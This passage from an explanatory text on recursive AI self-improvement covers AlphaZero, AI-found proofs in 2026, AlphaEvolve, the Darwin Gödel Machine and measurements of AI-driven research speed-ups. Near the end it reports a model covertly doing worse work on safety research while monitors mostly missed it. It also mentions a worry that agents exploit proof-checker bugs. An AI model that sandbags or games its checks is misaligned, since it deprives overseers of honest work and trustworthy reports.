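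The design of the loop also limited how much AlphaZero could improve. The network learned to choose moves from the difference between its own guesses and the search's choices, so as its guesses improved, the search corrected fewer of them and the network learned less from each game. A larger network or a longer search might have found more to correct, but AlphaZero could not give itself either. DeepMind's researchers had fixed the rules, the goal, the network's structure and the learning method, and playing better did not give AlphaZero more computing power for learning. In Good's argument, by contrast, each machine uses its abilities to design the next one.

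People also made the design changes between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had tested each newly trained network against the best earlier one, and replaced the old network only if the new one won more than 55% of their games. Silver and colleagues dropped this test and updated a single network continuously. They also stopped exploiting the symmetry of the Go board, because chess has no such symmetry. AlphaZero could not transfer its skill from one game to another, since each game needed its own network, trained from scratch.

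Eurisko could rewrite its own methods but soon ran out of useful changes, whereas AlphaZero became superhuman with a learning method it could not change. A fixed learning method can therefore take a machine well past the best people at one kind of task.

### A proof checker in place of the rules

Most proofs in mathematics leave gaps for an expert reader to fill, and experts sometimes disagree about whether a gap matters. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, settles such disagreements by having users write statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, rewrites their sum as 2(*a* + *b*), and observes that this is twice a whole number. After each step, Lean displays what remains to be proved, and it rejects any step that does not follow.

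A program can treat this as a game in which the position is what remains to be proved, a legal move is a step that Lean accepts, and the player wins when nothing remains. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's approach to this game. A network proposes steps, a search explores them, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed.

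Self-play in Go also supplies an opponent that improves at the same rate as the player. Mathematics has no opponent, so DeepMind had to find another source of suitable problems. It used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many versions of each, for a total of 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025). A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

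DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that the programs had together scored as many points as a silver medallist. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the search took up to three days on some of them, while the students had nine hours for all six. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants and trained on them before returning to the originals.

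Olympiad problems can be solved with school mathematics, and their setters already know a solution. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement that AI systems still struggled with general mathematical problems because of limits in their reasoning and training data.

### The results of 2026

General-purpose language models removed much of that difficulty within two years. In 2025 they solved five of the six Olympiad problems with proofs written in ordinary language. They could also use Lean without most of AlphaZero's machinery, by writing a proof, reading the checker's error messages and trying again. *Eureka* (2026) recounts a study of AlphaProof Nexus, a system that solved nine open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. A simple loop between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

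*Eureka* itself presents a public service built on such a loop. Using a freely available Chinese model with no special training in proofs, the service solved 670 of 672 problems in a benchmark based on the Putnam competition for American university students. It also completed 850 of 866 tasks that involved proving programs correct. The model's writing took 86% of the running time, and Lean's checking took only 9%.

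The first open problems that AI solved were minor. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of Erdős's conjectures in January, but that one of them had already appeared in a Chinese selection test for the 2012 Olympiad. Aletheia, a research agent from DeepMind, worked through 700 of Erdős's problems and solved four open ones by itself. In February, mathematicians gave AI teams a week to answer ten research questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

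By summer, AI models were solving famous problems. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about equations open since 1939, and Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the result by the next morning. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions from an unreleased model called Astra to ten open problems, each with a proof in Lean.

OpenAI's next release, in October, was much larger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that the company had given its model. About 63% of the results solved the whole problem, and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took on average about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber can use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

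Later that month, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science, was refuted. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to find values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to try. Clever methods need fewer steps, but according to the hypothesis the exponent must always grow in proportion to *n*.

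Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or pieces of words. The company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. An OpenAI model independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis at about the same time.

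The refutation does not settle the larger question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in early December. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. A method for 3-SAT that took 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would refute the hypothesis but still not count as easy. For 10,000 variables, it would need 2<sup>100</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. That is far fewer than 2<sup>10,000</sup>, but far more than the 10<sup>12</sup> steps of an *n*<sup>3</sup> method.

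The discovery doesn't make computers solve such puzzles any faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider calculated that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm only tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) likewise knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's earlier October results, but he expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to find uses for some of them. On the classical route, a machine can therefore be superhuman at a kind of reasoning for some time before the physical world changes much.

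djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the effect on mathematics as a whole by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The ranking measures attention and not difficulty, but problems that many people discuss have usually defeated many of them.

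Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single examples that disprove a general claim) made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. These figures do not support one possible explanation of the AI results, that computers are good at searching for counterexamples, which need less insight than proofs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

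On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer as the numbers grow. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are up to any point, and the hypothesis puts a tight limit on its error. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject.

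The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought was probably more than people had ever written in the language. Experts still needed only a day to confirm it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had examined closely. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

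The statement needed this care because a proof checker can't detect whether a formal statement matches the problem its users meant to pose. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a problem, the result may be a correct proof of the wrong statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to read only a short statement and the definitions behind it, while computers checked the 17 million lines.

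The checkers also had faults, which AI had become good at finding. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a cluster of bugs that appeared in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, as one of Eurisko's heuristics had exploited that program's scoring. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a checker with a mathematical proof of its reliability, and it was among those that accepted Alpöge's code.

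Nobody yet understands the proof the way mathematicians normally understand one. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at an English version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

A human attempt showed the value of the checker. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day. It was in ordinary mathematical prose, so readers had to look for mistakes themselves, and within hours some had used AI models to find problems in it.

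Alpöge guided Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. A later section discusses partnerships between people and machines.

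### Does the skill carry over?

AlphaZero could only play three games. The systems of 2026 are superhuman at finding proofs, also a narrow ability, but the underlying models are far more versatile. They can write software and discuss history, and the model behind *Eureka* solved Putnam problems without special training. If mathematical reasoning is simply careful thought, a machine that does it so well might soon reason equally well about business, medicine or politics.

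Some of the mathematics supports this, because the models often worked without a formal checker. Aletheia checks and revises its proofs in ordinary language. About 216 of OpenAI's 372 October results lacked a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues reported four days after the release that OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the 372 and repaired 14. Even if all 17 faulty results were among the 216, more than nine in ten of the 216 had survived so far. Readers may find more mistakes, but a model that depended on Lean to catch its errors would have done much worse. The models that found problems in Masullo's draft were also judging prose.

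Besides catching occasional slips, a checker makes repeated attempts useful. Suppose that a model solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts. If it tries 300 times, the chance of at least one correct proof is 95%, and Lean will identify it. A manager who asks for 300 plans for a new product has no such checker. One of the plans may be excellent, but someone still has to work out which, and trying them all would be far too expensive. A published list of solved problems can therefore make a model look more dependable than it would be on a task that allows only one attempt.

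This advantage grows with the length of the task. A model that made one mistake in every 10,000 lines would make 1,700 mistakes in a proof as long as Alpöge's. Lean detects each one, so the model can correct it before building on it. In a year-long project outside mathematics, an early misjudgement may go unnoticed until much of the later work depends on it.

The work on the Riemann hypothesis is evidence about long tasks, since it lasted for months and had parts that no program could check. Claude produced 17 million valid lines when Lean could test the result, but when it had to write an argument that a person could follow, it produced 250,000 pages that even Alpöge could not use. Both outputs concerned the same mathematics, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because a proof this long may have no short explanation. Still, Alpöge largely chose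 the direction of the work, which is another thing Lean cannot check. Claude might have chosen well by itself, but this project did not test that.

AI's ability may remain uneven even within mathematics. In an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt argued that it could stay "jagged" for a long time. He was speaking early in 2026, when people were still discussing whether AI could ever solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a prize of $1 million each. The proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, shows how quickly a limit on what AI can do may disappear. It doesn't contradict Litt, because a system can solve the hardest problem in a subject and still be poor at explaining the answer.

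AI developers can try to extend the method by building checkers for other fields. Tests already serve as partial checkers for software, although a program may pass every test and still not do what its users need. For essays or strategies, a developer can train a second model to give marks, but a model trained on those marks learns to produce whatever scores well, including any errors the marker consistently overlooks. Lean's users could deal with its bugs because a proof is either valid or not, so separate checkers should agree. Two models that mark business plans may agree because they learned the same prejudices from the same text, and a business might have to trade for years before anyone found out.

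## AI systems that do AI research

A computer can check only some of the work of AI research. It can test whether a program runs faster in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a decision about what to study next was right. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can do all of this work. The first systems to improve AI did the part that a computer could check.

### AlphaEvolve

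Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user gives it a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that runs the program and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens next:

1. The system picks an earlier version of the program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model with their scores, and the model proposes a change to the code.
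3. The system makes the change and runs the new version, first on easy tests and then, if it does well, on harder ones.
4. It records the score and uses it to decide which versions to build on later.

A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a slower, more capable one occasionally adds better ones. Bad ideas do little harm because they get low scores.

One result was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, and a machine that has run out of one can't use what is left of the other. Suppose that a job would take up a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives that machine the score

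−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Google's scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each scores −3. One on which it would take 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory scores about −10, because the job would strand most of the memory. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

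AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it relies on for ideas. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which the software first divides into blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the blocks, which made these multiplications 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It did this in days, while engineers had needed months for this kind of tuning.

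So an AI system had shortened the training of its own successor. AlphaEvolve also works better with a stronger language model, so there was a feedback loop, but a very weak one. The two percentages imply that the multiplications took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a method that needed no time would have saved about 5%. If software efficiency doubles once a year, it improves by 1% roughly every five days, so AlphaEvolve's contribution to training was equal to less than a week of ordinary progress.

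Its first contribution to chip design was even smaller. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but other design software independently found the same bits at a later stage. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips. The system had also found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

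AlphaEvolve can work only on problems for which someone can write an automatic test, and writing a good test may be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. People still decided what to improve and what counted as an improvement.

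### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same month as AlphaEvolve. It improves its own code, whereas AlphaEvolve improves a program that its user provides. It is named after the "Gödel machine", an idea that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, a Gödel machine would rewrite its code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice, so the Darwin version makes a change and tests it.

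Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a program that gave it instructions and two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other viewed and edited files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examined records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

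| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench: fixing problems in real Python projects | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot: writing programs in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements were sensible engineering changes. For example, later agents could view selected lines instead of a whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also carried over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agents to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

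Two comparisons show where the gains came from. In the first, the original agent did all the rewriting, however good its descendants became, and progress soon tapered off. Agents that were better at programming were therefore also better at improving agents, which is a small example of the proportionality that Chalmers's argument requires. In the second, the system kept only its latest version, so a single bad change held back every version after it. In the full experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

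Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent's test score shows how well it can improve itself. This may be only roughly true, since an agent can be good at fixing other people's programs but bad at thinking of improvements to its own. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead rates an agent by how well its descendants do.

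The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the language model that did all its reasoning, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, or the tests that defined improvement. Eurisko could in principle change more of itself, including the heuristics that edited heuristics, but it soon ran out of useful edits because it had so little knowledge. The language model in the newer system already contained a great deal of knowledge about programming. Later projects, such as Hyperagents, let the system edit the procedure for making changes as well.

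A single run took about two weeks and produced an agent about as good as the best publicly available ones designed by people, though not as good as the best commercial ones. To go much further, the system would have had to train a better language model, which takes far more computing than editing a few files. Only the large AI laboratories can train frontier models, and by 2026 they were using their own models for much of the work.

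### Code, work and progress

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026, according to a company securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Infobae also reported that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

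In September Anthropic had published a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks. The word needs explaining because people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it.

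Google DeepMind's figures for the same autumn look very different. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory's AI progress had not sped up significantly, and its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to greater computing power and investment in the organisation.

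These reports may conflict less than they seem to, because how much code AI writes, how much work it leads and how fast research progresses are three different quantities. A laboratory can use AI to write much of its code and still progress slowly.

Code is the easiest output to count but the least informative about progress. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026, which its *When AI builds itself* called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One quarter later the figure was more than 45-fold. If both figures use the same baseline, engineers were producing more than five times as much code as in the previous quarter, but it is hard to believe that they were five times as useful.

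Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, analysed what can be inferred from such numbers. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then a researcher whose coding suddenly took no time could finish twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. A much larger increase in code means that the proportions have changed, and that people now ask for code they would once have done without. The extra code has some value, but probably less per line than the code they would have written anyway. Somebody also has to review it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* identified human review as the new bottleneck.

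The share of work that Claude leads is more informative, but it doesn't translate directly into speed either. If a laboratory had a fixed amount of work and Claude took over 26% of it without taking up any of people's time, the laboratory could finish all the work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude's share is mostly easy tasks or experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

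The hardest part of research to hand over to AI systems is deciding what to do. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions to see whether it could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. According to The Next Web, its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This suggests the models' research judgement was improving quickly. But people probably chose worse than usual at those points, so the result doesn't mean Claude would have run the whole project better.

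About 88% of code changes at Google still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, which counts all the code that Claude wrote, even when an engineer told it what to write. Google's steady progress also doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI. As ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort to keep its pace, and AI may have supplied some of the increase.

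That may be why Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded different a few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November. According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. In Ord's broad sense of the term, this can be true without any acceleration. Progress may also have sped up after October, or the two statements may conflict.

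### METR's measurements

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so staff surveys are not a good way to measure it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the trial, 16 programmers were given a total of 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

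METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) highlighted the results. Programmers from the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Such trials become harder to run as the tools improve, because the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

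Anthropic used a survey of its own staff as evidence in a February 2026 risk report. In a review that May, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and pointed out that people had judged such things badly in earlier research.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

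Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models are.

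AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the original index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI was doing very little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. A new method discovered by people can therefore double the pace by itself. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the doubling at Anthropic was in addition to the earlier one.

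METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. Globaia, in a summary of the assessment, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and that AI mostly speeds up human researchers. The models cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own, although Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life".

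Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private statements from August. In the public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it might plausibly have passed that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

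The evidence makes it likely that work at Anthropic has really sped up, and that AI is the main cause. AI now does a substantial part of designing its successors, which is more than the third of the five steps along the classical route requires. The fourth step is harder to establish, because a one-time doubling of speed could come from a tool that helps everyone by the same amount forever. The feedback sustains itself only if the improved models bring the next improvement sooner, and that depends on the research returns, *r*.

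### Estimates of *r*

The number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles is *r*. If AI does all the research, the feedback speeds up when *r* is above 1. Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the past growth rates of efficiency and research effort. If a field's efficiency doubled every eight months while its research effort doubled every twelve, *r* was about 12/8, or 1.5.

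In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the available estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Much of the evidence came from researchers at Epoch AI, who had found values of about 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded that the value for AI software is probably above 1. In a later model, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

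That range covers completely different futures. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and that doubling the effort doubles the pace (*λ* = 1 in the growth equation):

| *r* | Second doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | many centuries |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | about 6 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | about 2.5 years |

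If the first doubling took six months, all these times would be half as long. With an *r* of 0.4, improvement would nearly stop after a few doublings. With an *r* of 3.6, efficiency would be a thousand times higher within three years, unless it reached its ceiling first.

Better data would narrow the range, but estimates that count only researchers as effort would still credit them with discoveries that also needed computers. In the past, laboratories hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow very quickly while the number of computers stayed almost the same, and no laboratory has ever been in that situation.

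### Are experiments the bottleneck?

If researchers mostly need time to think, then a million AI researchers will make rapid progress on the computers a laboratory already has. If they mostly need to run experiments, they will spend their time waiting for a turn. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Let *K* be the computing power available for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. A standard formula for the research effort they produce together is

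*R* = (½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*)

Suppose that *K*, *L* and *R* all start at 1 and only the labour increases:

| Elasticity *σ* | *R* with 10 times the labour | *R* with 100 times the labour | Upper limit of *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

When *σ* is below 1, extra labour soon adds almost nothing. In this example, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could at most double the research effort. When *σ* is above 1, thinking can replace experiments, so extra labour can increase the research effort without limit.

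Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure *σ* in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how the companies' mix of researchers and computers changed with the price of each. Their first model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would allow an explosion. In a second model, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, so that the same computers can run fewer of them each year. This gave an elasticity close to zero, which would prevent an explosion. The data covered only four companies and could not show which model was right.

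The choice depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large systems. Researchers test many ideas on small models, which takes little computing power, and use the results to estimate the effect at full size. But some ideas work only at one scale, and a laboratory may not discover this until after a large run. AI systems doing research could also make better use of the available computers by designing more informative experiments, catching errors before a run begins and stopping hopeless runs early. This would save computing time, but it wouldn't help with questions that can be answered only by doing a large run.

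A software explosion would partly relieve its own computing bottleneck. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half as much computing, so it can run twice as many experiments at that level. This doesn't help if researchers need to test their ideas on the strongest models, since those will also have grown.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given both sides some support. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, he wrote that better algorithms account for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Progress can therefore be fast without ever-larger training runs, which counts against Whitfill and Wu's second model. But Kaplan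 also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory may need to run an enormous number of experiments to find an algorithm that lets the final training run use little computing power.

Estimates differ on how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of progress. Anthropic once estimated that this would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which would be a factor of around 40, since staff had reported working about four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that a factor of 5 would be enough. It put the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about 8.

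These guesses imply a threshold that *r* must exceed for the feedback to speed up. If fivefold labour doubles the pace, and the same relation holds as labour grows further, the pace grows as labour to the power 0.43, and the threshold is 1/0.43, or about 2.3. If doubling the pace takes 8 times the labour, the threshold is 3, and if it takes 40 times, the threshold is 5.3. Eth and Davidson's evidence makes a value above 1 likely, but 2.3 is towards the top of the range that Davidson later used.

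The calculation treats better AI only as more labour of the same quality, which is pessimistic because a model that chose better experiments would get more out of every computer. It is also optimistic in one respect, because a real bottleneck may tighten as labour grows, as it does in the first row of the table. On present evidence, an explosion driven by software alone is possible, but an *r* slightly above 1 would not be enough to start it unless thinking can replace a large share of the experiments. Laboratories are buying computers as fast as they can, and having more of them would make an explosion easier to start.

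### When might AI replace the researchers?

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. All of its contributors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

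The estimate matters because the forecasters expect the speed-up to compound. If AI has already doubled the pace, improvements that would otherwise have taken until 2029 could arrive more than a year earlier, and they would speed up the work again. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also believes it is close to dramatically faster progress.

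Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who helped to produce Epoch AI's estimates of *r*, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two forecasts differ partly because full automation covers far more than AI research. But a 20% chance before 2029 is still well below the odds that the AI Futures Project gives for a similar event before 2028.

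In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that AI progress needs experiments and data as well as thought, so automating the thinking would leave the other two as bottlenecks. Erdil also argued from Moravec's paradox that the abilities AI still lacks, such as carrying out a long project in a changing world, may need much more computing power than reasoning did. The proofs of 2026 weaken this second argument only a little, because mathematics is the kind of thinking that the paradox predicts will be easiest for machines.

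METR's assessment supports the early forecast on the speed of present progress, but the forecast also requires models to go from helping researchers to replacing them. The share of work led by models rose from 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests that this change could happen quickly. However, the remaining work is probably the hardest to automate, and the rise may slow when models have to choose research problems. If a laboratory's progress stayed fast after its researchers stopped choosing the experiments, that would be a sign that models were replacing them.

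Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, is already in some doubt. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of graded items when coding tasks were framed as AI capabilities work, but only about 10% when matched tasks were framed as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

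## Robots that learn, from Cog to humanoids

AlphaZero, Claude and the programs that rewrite their own code don't have bodies. If the embodiment thesis is right, they can't reach general intelligence, because that requires sensing and acting through a body. Rodney Brooks began building robots based on this idea at MIT in the 1980s. His robots fell far short of human intelligence, and language models later surpassed them at intellectual work without having bodies. But a program without a body, however intelligent, still depends on people or other machines to lift, carry and repair things.

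### The world as its own model

The Stanford Cart took pictures, built a map, planned a path and only then moved. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that robots that work this way rest on a mistaken belief that intelligence works on symbols, which a separate vision system will one day supply. In one standard puzzle for AI programs, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the programmer describes the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. The programmer has already done part of the thinking by choosing what to mention, and the description doesn't help a program decide whether the bananas are rotten.

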